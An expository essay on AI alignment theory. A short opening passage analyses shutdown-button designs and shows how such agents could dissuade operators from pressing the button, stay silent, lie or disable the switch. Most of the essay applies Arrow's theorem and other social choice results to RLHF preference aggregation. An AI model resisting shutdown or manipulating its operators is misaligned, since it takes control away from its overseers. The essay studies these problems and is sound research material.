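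An agent that gives lexical priority to obeying shutdown orders also has a reason to tamper with the button. Suppose that people will press it with probability 0.3, and that the shutdown mechanism fails one time in a hundred. The agent then has a 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 chance of failing to carry out an order. If it dissuades people from pressing, and the probability falls to 0.1, the chance of failure falls to 0.001. The agent will therefore interfere with the button no matter how much this sets back its other goals, which is the behaviour that lexical priority was supposed to prevent.

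A designer could limit the priority to orders that people have already given. Before any order, the agent would then foresee that one would end its work, and would have the same incentive to prevent the order as an ordinary agent, worth 1.2 in the earlier example. A designer could instead have the agent ignore probabilities below some threshold, say one in a million. That lets the agent work, but it would also ignore a thousand separate risks of just under one in a million, which add up to nearly one in a thousand.

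Dropping the Archimedean property, a technical assumption, does not show the conflict to be an artifact. The priority either determines everything the agent does or does not apply when the agent has a reason to resist shutdown.

### Honest warnings

Suppose an operator is about to switch off a flood-warning system because she thinks it is a test version. The agent running the system could take a minute to tell her that it is live.

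The compensated agent gains nothing by telling her, since it values shutdown as much as staying on. The neutral agent won't tell her either, because spending a minute on it would mean less work done whenever it shuts down, and would only delay the shutdown. An agent that gives lexical priority to existing orders would tell her, but it would be just as willing to lie if a lie worked better. The robot in the off-switch game has a good reason to tell her, since it wants her to choose well. If it couldn't reach her and was confident enough that she was mistaken, it would disable the switch.

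All these designs have a similar drawback. Indifference and neutrality make an agent leave the button alone by making it ignore what is at stake in a shutdown, including what its operators would want it to consider. An agent that does consider the stakes leaves the button alone only while its beliefs and values favour doing so. Lexical priority is meant to combine the two approaches by making the agent ignore the stakes only when an order is involved, but small probabilities of an order prevent it from keeping those cases separate from the rest.

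This drawback comes partly from Thornley's second clause, which forbids trying to prevent a press of the shutdown button by any means. Read literally, it forbids honest warnings as well as lies. Soares and colleagues proposed a weaker ban on manipulation and deception, which allows warnings but brings back the problem of defining manipulation.

People can also make up for the agent's lack of motive. If a second operator checks each shutdown before it takes effect, a neutral agent can run the flood warnings without anyone relying on it to speak up. Her checks take time, and that time grows with the number of agents she has to watch.

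## Arrow's theorem and the aggregation of human preferences for AI

The robot in the off-switch game serves one human, but a chatbot serves millions of users who want different things, and its developers need a single standard of good behaviour to train it on. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved, in a 1950 paper and a 1951 book, that no method of merging people's rankings into one satisfies all five of a set of conditions that each look modest.

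### Majority cycles

Suppose three people rank three answers that a chatbot could give to the same question:

- Person 1: A, B, C
- Person 2: B, C, A
- Person 3: C, A, B

The obvious way to combine the rankings is a majority vote on each pair. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although no individual's do. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

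The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever decides the order of voting. If the group votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins. In his 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow thought that such a cycle had recently occurred in Congress over federal aid to schools, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

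### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow listed properties that a voting method should have and asked which methods have them all, whereas earlier writers had studied methods one at a time.

An aggregation rule takes a list of everyone's rankings, R₁ to Rₙ, and returns a collective ranking R. Rankings may contain ties. "x Rᵢ y" means that person i likes x at least as much as y, and "x Pᵢ y" means that i strictly prefers x. R and P without a subscript are the collective versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their standard form:

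| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted preferences | The rule gives a result whatever rankings people have | The rule covers every list R₁, …, Rₙ of complete and transitive rankings |
| Collective ranking | The result is complete and transitive | x R y or y R x; if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
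| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y | If every Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ order x and y alike, then R and R′ order x and y alike |
| No dictator | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail | There is no person d such that, for every list and every x and y, x P_d y implies x P y |

According to the theorem, no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people. With only two options, majority voting meets them all.

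With three people and three options, there are 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so there are 13³ = 2,197 possible lists of rankings. A rule assigns one of the 13 rankings to each list, which makes 13 to the power of 2,197 possible rules, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Each of them breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting on pairs breaks the requirement that the result always be a ranking, because it can produce a cycle. Letting one person decide everything breaks only the condition that rules out a dictator.

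Arrow called his conditions value judgments. His 1950 list required that an option never fall in the collective ranking because someone comes to like it more, and that no collective preference be ruled out in advance. Together with independence, these two conditions imply unanimity, which was not on the list.

### Why the conditions conflict

The proof shows that one person always ends up with power over collective decisions. The lecture slides *Elegant proof of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* use a version from the economist Amartya Sen that relies on decisive groups. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever anyone else thinks. By unanimity, the group of everyone is decisive.

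Under Arrow's conditions, a group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in a group G prefers x and everyone else prefers y. Let G's members rank x, y, z in that order, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. The collective ranking then has x above y by assumption and y above z because everyone agrees, so by transitivity it has x above z. The people outside G could have ranked x and z either way, and by independence only individual rankings of x and z affect how the two are ranked collectively. So G is decisive for x over z, meaning that its shared preference prevails whatever others prefer, and similar steps extend this to the remaining pairs.

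A decisive group of two or more people always contains a smaller one. Split G into two parts and suppose that people have these rankings:

- The first part of G: x, y, z
- The second part of G: y, z, x
- Everyone else: z, x, y

This is the majority cycle again, with groups in place of individuals. All of G prefers y to z, so the collective ranking puts y above z. If it also puts x above z, the first part of G is decisive, because nobody else prefers x to z. If it doesn't, then by completeness z is at least as good as x, and since y is above z, y is also above x. Only the second part of G prefers y to x, so the second part is decisive.

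We can keep splitting the decisive group in the same way until only one person remains, who is a dictator. The argument relies mostly on independence, which lets us infer a group's general power to decide from a single victory under one particular list of rankings.

### Preference training as aggregation

Developers train language models on human comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual steps.

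Raters first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

where r is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 percent of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. The number β sets how strongly the rewards count.

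The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise. Under this model, if 60 percent of choices favour A over B, then A is slightly better for everyone and raters often make mistakes. But the pooled data would look the same if 60 percent of raters always preferred A and 40 percent always preferred B. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call information such as the rater's identity "hidden context", because it affects the choices but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms poorer students.

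When raters disagree, the reward model settles the conflict between them, so it is an aggregation rule, whether or not the developer thought of the raters as voters. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the rule deliberately. Some developers have a model compare answers according to written principles, but then people must agree on the principles and on what to do when the principles conflict.

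### Bradley–Terry fitting and the Borda count

The rule implicit in this training is the Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks the answers exactly as the Borda count does.

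The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. If the prediction were too low, raising the answer's reward would make the data more probable. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has a higher predicted share of wins. Ranking answers by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the share of comparisons they win, which is their Borda score divided by the number of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual shares to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

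Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and that each rater compares every pair:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three raters | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two raters | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Borda score | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted reward, with C set to 0 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The fitted model ranks B first. It predicts that only 42 percent of raters prefer A to B and that 78 percent prefer A to C, although the actual figure is 60 percent in both cases. The two errors cancel out in A's average.

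The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any reward to any answer. Real reward models are neural networks that have to generalize from the answers raters saw, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

### What the Borda count gives up

The Borda count always produces a complete and transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence. If the five raters had compared only A and B, A would have won by three to two. Adding C puts B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

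Arrow's condition strictly concerns a fixed set of options, and Borda violates it in that form too. If the two raters who rank the answers B, C, A switch to B, A, C, no rater's preference between A and B changes. But A now has 8 points and B has 7, so A comes first.

Optimization magnifies the difference. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often, and β is 10. After training on all three answers, the model gives B about 21 times as often as A, but after training on A and B alone, it gives A about 58 times as often as B.

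In RLHF, the options are usually answers sampled from a language model, so the number that resemble C depends on chance and the model's tendencies. Each paraphrase of C adds three points to A and five to B. With one version of C, B leads A 7 to 6, and with two, B leads 12 to 9. Halpern and colleagues consider this problem especially natural for language models, which produce many wordings of the same answer.

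Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the three who favour A claim to prefer C to B, the scores become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport.

Many developers replace each split vote among raters with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the rule into Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins against both B and C, so this step changes the winner to A with the same five raters. Copeland's rule also violates independence. In the three-person cycle, each answer wins one contest, so all three tie. If person 3 moves C below A, A wins two contests and rises above B, although nobody has changed their ranking of A and B.

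Training a limited reward model can violate even unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat written principles such as helpfulness as voters. In their examples, every principle favours one answer over another, yet the best-fitting reward model gives the first answer a lower reward. A limited model can't match every comparison, and matching those between very different answers reduces the loss more, so it may get a small unanimous difference wrong. They proved that this can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks. They also found that linear reward models respect unanimity under idealized conditions on the comparisons, which a developer might approximate by choosing the data carefully.

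### Sen's liberal paradox

None of Arrow's conditions sets aside a private sphere. Arrow thought that a person's preferences about matters that are "none of his business" should perhaps not count, but that deciding which matters those are is itself a value judgment. In 1970 Sen proposed a condition that protects a private sphere, which he called minimal liberalism. It requires that at least two people each have a pair of options on which their own preference prevails, because the options differ only in something private to that person. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy this condition, respect unanimity and pick an option for every possible set of preferences.

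Amartya Sen's example concerns a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either the prude reads it, the lewd man reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most enjoy making the prude read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread.

The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his, so the rule ranks "nobody" above "the prude". The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that choice is his, so the rule ranks "the lewd man" above "nobody". Both men prefer "the prude" to "the lewd man", so the rule ranks them in that order too. Every option now ranks below another, so the rule cannot choose one.

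### Mishra's argument

Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. He concluded from Arrow's theorem that there is "no unique voting protocol to universally align AI systems" by democratic means. He also concluded from Sen's theorem that such a process can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one rater, and that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. His reading resembles that of the political scientist William Riker, who took Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible (*Social Choice Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

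Arrow's theorem implies that any rule for combining raters' rankings of three or more answers, including the rule implicit in training, violates at least one of five conditions. It doesn't imply that the rule must treat raters unequally. The Borda count, for example, gives every rater's ranking the same weight but violates independence. Arrow's conditions rule out a dictator but don't require equal treatment. As Mishra notes, a rule that gave all the power to two raters would have no dictator.

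Nor is uniqueness what the theorem is about. It shows that no rule meets all five conditions, which leaves open how many rules meet four. There are many, and they disagree. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place rankings, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so a third method, ranked pairs, drops the narrowest one (A over B) and puts B first. Mishra is right that reasonable rules can lead to different models, but the evidence for this comes from examples like this one.

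His conclusion goes further than Sen's theorem. The theorem shows that rights and unanimity conflict for some sets of preferences, but not that a chatbot's actual users have such preferences. Even when they do, a rule can protect rights by giving up unanimity. In Sen's example, it could let the lewd man read the book and the prude decline it, which respects both men's private choices and overrides the one preference they share. The claim that a model will be misaligned with every user needs further assumptions. If all users share one model and two of them want opposite things from it, at least one of them will be dissatisfied. That follows without Sen's theorem, and a third user could still be perfectly satisfied.

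Mishra's illustration doesn't produce the conflict either. One rater ranks three statements about a political party in the order 3, 1, 2, and another ranks them 2, 3, 1. Their rights put 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, which is consistent with their only shared preference, 3 over 1. If the second rater had ranked the statements 1, 2, 3, both would have preferred 1 to 2, which would complete a cycle. Mishra also calls Sen's theorem stronger than Arrow's because it needs neither independence nor a transitive ranking. But Sen's theorem needs minimal liberalism, which Arrow's doesn't, so neither theorem is more general than the other.

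He recommends that developers disclose how they combine raters' judgments, for instance in the model card (a document that describes a model and its training), or agree on one rule for the whole industry. Otherwise two companies could collect identical judgments and build models that behave differently, and an auditor would not know why. This advice is sound, and the five-rater case supports it better than either impossibility theorem does, because replacing split votes with majority verdicts alone changed the winning answer.

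He also concludes that developers should give up on universal alignment and build a family of models, each aligned with a particular group of users or a particular task. Smaller groups may well agree more, which would make conflicts less frequent, but both theorems still apply to them. If three teachers choosing a chatbot for their school rank its possible answers, their majority preferences can form a cycle, and any rule that combines their rankings has to break at least one of Arrow's conditions.

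## Whether Arrow's conditions fit the aggregation of human values

Arrow had elections and economic policy in mind. By contrast, a company that trains a chatbot on its users' preferences can ask people how much they care, decides which answers they compare, and never needs a ranking of every possible answer. Giving up one of Arrow's conditions may therefore be a smaller loss for the company than for an electorate, though the size of the loss varies considerably by condition.

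### Strength of preference

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so a rater who slightly prefers A to B counts as much as one whom B would seriously harm. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he thought comparing one person's satisfaction with another's was meaningless.

Suppose we ask for numbers anyway. Ana gives answer A 10 points and answer B 4, and Ben gives them 2 and 5. The totals are 12 for A and 9 for B. Adding points always produces a complete and transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator. Its ranking of A and B depends only on the points people gave to A and B. So it meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for numbers.

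Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this works only if people's points are comparable with each other's. Ben's choices would look the same if he had used a scale three times as long and given the answers 6 and 15 points, but then B would win by 19 to 16. If a rule must give the same result whichever scale each person uses, we can rescale the points of everyone who prefers A to B so that A gets 1 and B gets 0, which makes a mild preference look the same as a desperate one. Points for a third answer could help measure the strength of a preference, but independence rules out using them. The rule can then use only each person's order of A and B, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

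In *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, Muandet (2022) proved a similar result about machine learning from several sources of data, such as hospitals that cannot share records. With three or more sources, the only algorithm that meets his conditions learns from just one of them. He attributes this to the lack of a common scale. But his independence condition already rules out using anything beyond each source's ranking of the models, so his theorem is closer to Arrow's than to Sen's.

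People compare strengths of preference in ordinary life, and rough comparisons can settle some cases while leaving others open. Sen's example was Nero, who supposedly enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can conclude that Rome was worse off without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and other Romans' suffering. Suppose Ana gains 6 points if the chatbot gives answer A instead of B, and Ben loses 3. Then A is better unless one of Ben's points is worth more than two of Ana's. Someone who is sure only that one of Ben's points is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 of Ana's can choose A. If Ben lost 5 points, the same person could not say which answer was better, and the collective ranking would be incomplete.

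### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

The standard positive result is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It shows that a collective preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it satisfies the expected-utility conditions, as each individual's preferences do, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) uses the theorem to justify adding up users' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also uses a sum of utilities as the target for a reward model.

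The proof starts with two gambles that give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the collective is too. The collective's utility therefore depends only on the individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between any two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of its values under the two gambles, and so is the collective's. A function that always takes midpoints to midpoints is a weighted sum plus a constant.

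The theorem does not supply the weights. If we triple Ben's utility numbers and cut his weight to a third, the weighted sum stays the same. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the scales, and that requires the comparison between people's utilities that Arrow rejected. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond also objected to treating the collective as an expected-utility agent. If two patients equally need the same kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, but the coin toss scores no higher than either outcome in a weighted sum that values the two equally.

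Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do in their theory, sets the scale of each person's utilities by how consistently they choose. Someone who picks A over B 95 percent of the time has a utility difference of 2.9 in favour of A, and someone who picks B over A 73 percent of the time has a difference of 1 in favour of B, so the sum favours A. But consistency is a poor measure of how much people care, since someone may waver over a decision because it matters to them.

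Another common method scores everyone's options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best. With only A and B on offer, Ana's preference for A and Ben's for B cancel out. Now suppose there is a third answer, C, which Ben finds appalling and Ana places halfway between the other two. Ben's scale now runs from C at 0 to B at 1, with A at 0.9, so A beats B by 1.9 to 1. The method makes people's preferences comparable, but it does so by violating Arrow's independence condition, since Ben's dislike of C changes the result between A and B.

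### Why independence looks reasonable

Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after people have voted. He thought officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and count the ballots as if it had never been there. The condition is also convenient because a developer can't list every answer a chatbot might give, and a rule that meets the condition can compare two answers without knowing what people think of the others. It also prevents anyone from rigging the result by adding an option that nobody expects to win.

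Defenders of Borda-type rules reply that where raters place C can be evidence of how strongly they prefer A or B. In the earlier example, three raters ranked the answers A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. The three who preferred A put B directly below it, while the two who preferred B put C between B and A. If a wider gap in a ranking indicates a stronger preference, B's supporters cared more. The Borda count, which takes these gaps into account, put B first.

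Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls Arrow's independence condition "unjustifiably strong". He lets the collective ranking of two options also depend on how many options each person places between them. The Borda count is then the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition, Arrow's other conditions, equal treatment of voters and options, and a mild consistency requirement.

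Maskin's argument suits elections better than chatbots. The number of options a person ranks between A and B is a fair sign of how strongly they prefer one to the other if the options are spread evenly, but a language model may produce ten paraphrases of C and one version of everything else. Hollender and Kraiczy cite 2025 work by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that solves part of this problem by reweighting the comparisons in Bradley–Terry training so that the method satisfies a condition about near-copies. A developer can therefore give up independence and still keep some of the protection it offered.

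Conitzer and colleagues similarly conclude from the literature since Arrow that a rule for combining rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictators, ruling groups and people with a veto.

### Preferences along a single line

The condition of unrestricted preferences requires a rule to work for every possible combination of individual rankings. This makes sense for a constitution, because the people writing it don't know what future voters will want. An AI developer can look at what people want, and if their rankings share enough structure, the combinations that would make the rule fail may never come up.

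The best-known structure of this kind is single-peaked preferences, which the economist Duncan Black identified in the 1940s. Suppose a chatbot's answers to a medical question differ only in caution, from level 1, which refuses to help, to level 5, which explains everything. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite level and likes an answer less the further it lies from that level on either side. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of people is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the median favourite beats every other option. For example, if five people's favourites are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, level 2 wins because the three people with the lowest favourites prefer it to anything higher, and everyone except the first person prefers it to level 1.

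When preferences are single-peaked, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the three rankings that produce Condorcet's cycle are not single-peaked in any arrangement of the options. With three options on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but in the cycle every option is somebody's last choice.

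Most sets of answers differ in more than one respect. Once people care about both caution and length, majority preferences can again form cycles. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that, with two or more such dimensions, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any option to any other.

### Answers with shared features

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model closer to real training, called linear social choice. It describes each answer with a list of numbers called features. Each person has a weight for every feature and ranks answers by the weighted sum. The reward model must also be a weighted sum of the features, so that it can score answers nobody has compared.

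Assuming that rewards are linear in an answer's features restricts both the preferences people can have and what the rule can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which three answers have a single feature with the values 0, 1 and 2. Only two of the six possible rankings can then occur, ascending and descending, and majority cycles are impossible. But with two features and three answers that don't lie on a line, all six rankings can occur, and so can a majority cycle. The restriction on preferences therefore doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem in general, and the restriction on the reward model creates new problems.

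Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training, and any other method that minimizes a convex loss of the usual kind, can violate unanimity in this model. Their proof uses six answers in three nearly identical pairs. Here is a version with numbers:

| Answer | Features | Score from two thirds of raters (weights 1, 4) | Score from one third (weights −1, 0) | Fitted reward (weights 0.42, 0.09) |
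|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| A′ | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| B | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| B′ | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| C′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rater prefers C′ to C, but the trained model gives C the higher reward. To rank this pair correctly, the model would have to weight the second feature more than twice as heavily as the first. B's lead over C would then be more than three times A's lead over B, although the raters split two to one on both comparisons. The model instead fits the disputed comparisons, where the differences are larger.

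The example also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward model to produce the majority's ranking if the majority's preferences form a ranking that the model can represent. Two thirds of the raters share a ranking that a weighted sum can represent, but training doesn't produce it.

Training on majority verdicts instead of individual votes restores majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest violates unanimity in some cases. The model can't always represent all the majority preferences, so the rule has to override some of them. Without the margins, the rule treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one.

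They also constructed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It starts from each answer's Copeland score, the number of majority contests the answer wins. First place goes to the highest-scoring answer that some weighted sum can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule then fills second place in the same way, and so on. A computer can do this efficiently. The rule also ranks an answer first whenever a majority does, and an answer in first place stays there if someone comes to like it more.

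These guarantees assume that a weighted sum captures every rater's ranking and that the developer knows all the majority preferences and which are unanimous. Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and don't claim that their rule trains better chatbots.

Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to keep ordinary training and change the data. Their method guarantees unanimity, even for answers outside the training data, if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the two answers in each comparison are always the same distance apart. It still fails majority consistency, but they doubt that this condition is desirable here. If 51 percent of votes come from one group and 49 percent from another, majority consistency requires the model to use the first group's weights, and it would switch to the second group's if the shares were reversed. Many people would prefer a model somewhere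 in between.

Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and measure how far a weighted sum falls short of unanimity and majority consistency. They add a separate correction to each answer's reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies both conditions, dropping some majority preferences where these form a cycle. In the three-answer example, adding 1.001 to the reward of the middle answer moves it from second place to first. But a correction for one answer doesn't help the model score a new one, so only the weighted sum is useful after training. They therefore also adjusted the weights to reduce violations, which led to 16 percent fewer violations than ordinary linear training on a dataset of people's opinions.

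Arrow's unanimity condition matters less when the voters are people than when they are written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy note that agreement becomes unlikely as the number of raters grows, so the condition seldom applies to a million users. Dropping it doesn't help much, though. Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that, as long as no comparison is fixed in advance, Arrow's other conditions then allow only rules that reverse one person's preferences or rank everything equal.

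### One answer, a lottery or several models

A chatbot has to give an answer, and its developer does not have to rank the others. Choosing only a winner avoids Arrow's condition that the collective preference be complete and transitive, but another impossibility theorem then applies. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a rule always picks one winner, and at least three options can win, then either the rule has a dictator or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

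The proof derives a condition similar to independence. Suppose x wins, and then one person changes their reported ranking and y wins. If no one can gain by lying, that person's old ranking must place x above y, or someone who held it would gain by reporting the new one. The new ranking must place y above x for the same reason. So a single person can switch the winner from x to y only by changing how they rank those two options.

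How much this matters depends on the raters. A contractor paid to compare answers for an hour has little reason to lie, but an organized political group rating answers about its opponents has a good reason to.

Picking a rater at random and using her favourite answer avoids the theorem. Nobody gains by lying, because a report counts only when it decides the outcome, and an answer that everyone puts first always wins. But this lottery never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose two people each value their own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a third answer at 9. The lottery is worth 5 to each on average, while the third answer would be worth 9. Gibbard proved in 1977 that no lottery based on rankings can fix this without encouraging lies or sometimes picking an option that everyone likes less than another.

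Wojtowicz and colleagues found a second way to discourage lies, which works if people's utilities are weighted sums of features. Each person votes between two possible answers to every question the model will face, and the majority decides each one. Because utilities add up across questions, the result on one question doesn't change what anyone wants on another, so nobody gains by lying. But a bare majority with mild preferences outvotes a large minority with strong ones.

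Other lotteries aim to balance voters' preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy note that one training method, which treats the choice of answers as a game, gives the same result as a voting rule Peter Fishburn proposed in 1984. In the three-person cycle, the rule gives each answer a one-third chance. For any fixed alternative, a randomly chosen person is then as likely to prefer the lottery's answer as the alternative. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so this needs no new mechanism. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may even be unfair, since any one answer leaves something out. They also suggest choosing several answers that together represent the voters and listing them as bullet points. Neither a lottery nor a list suits a question about a drug dose.

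Finally, a developer can avoid aggregating preferences by giving different people different models. If one user likes blunt replies and another likes gentle ones, each can have a model that suits them. This works as long as an answer affects only the person who asked for it, so it doesn't work for a system that allocates kidneys or for a request for help with harassing a neighbour.

Requiring less of the collective ranking is less useful than any of these. Suppose the rule ranks A above B only when everyone prefers A, and otherwise ranks them equal. Its strict preferences never form a cycle and it has no dictator, but everyone has a veto, so with millions of users it would rank nearly all answers equal.

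### Riker, Mackie and the will of the people

Political scientists have already had a similar argument about democracy. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker gave two reasons to doubt that votes reveal a popular will. First, reasonable voting methods can produce different winners from the same preferences. Second, when majorities form cycles, the result depends on who sets the agenda and who votes strategically, but outsiders see only the final vote. He concluded that elections are valuable because they let people remove bad rulers.

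Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare in practice. He reexamined the historical cases that Riker and others had cited, including votes in Congress over slavery, and argued that almost all of them rested on mistakes about what the voters wanted. Calculations that show frequent cycles often assume that every ranking is equally likely. Under that assumption, with many voters, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 9 percent for three options and 49 percent for ten. Real voters' rankings resemble one another, which makes cycles less likely.

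Mackie's reply seems strong for elections with a few well-known options. It is harder to apply to AI, because a chatbot has far more possible answers and developers usually collect too few comparisons from each person to find out how often cycles occur.

Riker's point about voting methods also holds without cycles. In the five-rater example, A beats both B and C, so there is no cycle, yet the Borda count picks B and Copeland's rule picks A. But disagreement between methods in close cases doesn't make every result arbitrary. If 90 percent of people rank the same one of three answers first, both methods choose it.

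Conitzer and colleagues see the disagreement between rules as a reason to study them. They argue that social choice theory should guide alignment from the start, including the choice of who gives feedback. Developers have often hired raters through online labour platforms, but they could instead use methods from the theory, such as those for selecting representative citizens' assemblies. Conitzer and colleagues also argue that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Free-text feedback meets the first two requirements but, with the methods of 2024, not the third.

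Advocates of using social choice theory in AI alignment expect a fairer system, more accurate judgments on factual questions and wider public acceptance, though the last is a guess about how people will react. Developers can use the theory to see what each aggregation rule gives up, but someone still has to decide which loss is acceptable, and users may disagree about that too.

### Impossibility theorems about future populations

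In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) thinks Arrow's theorem may not be the main obstacle for AI, since an AI system could learn more about people than a ballot reveals. He is more worried about population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

A simple version of the problem involves three possible futures:

| Future | Who exists | Total welfare |
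|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at welfare level 100 | 100,000 |
| P+ | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a million others at 1 | 1,101,000 |
| Q | The same 1,001,000 people as in P+, all at 2 | 2,002,000 |

P+ seems better than P, because everyone in P gains and the additional people have lives worth living. Q seems better than P+, because the same people exist, their total welfare is higher, and they are all equally well off. But many people also think P is better than Q, in which a million people have lives barely worth living. These judgments form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking is consistent with all three.

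Gustaf Arrhenius proved impossibility theorems from weaker conditions. One of them, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of its conditions. One condition is that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a single utility function, because it would silently settle every such conflict and then act on the result. He proposes that they be uncertain about their objectives and calculates how uncertain they must be. If a system is sure of any two of the three judgments above, it must reject the third by transitivity, so it must leave at least two open. It could instead spread its confidence over several complete rankings. Each ranking violates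 at least one judgment, so at least one judgment fails with a probability of a third or more. With n conflicting judgments, this minimum is 1/n.

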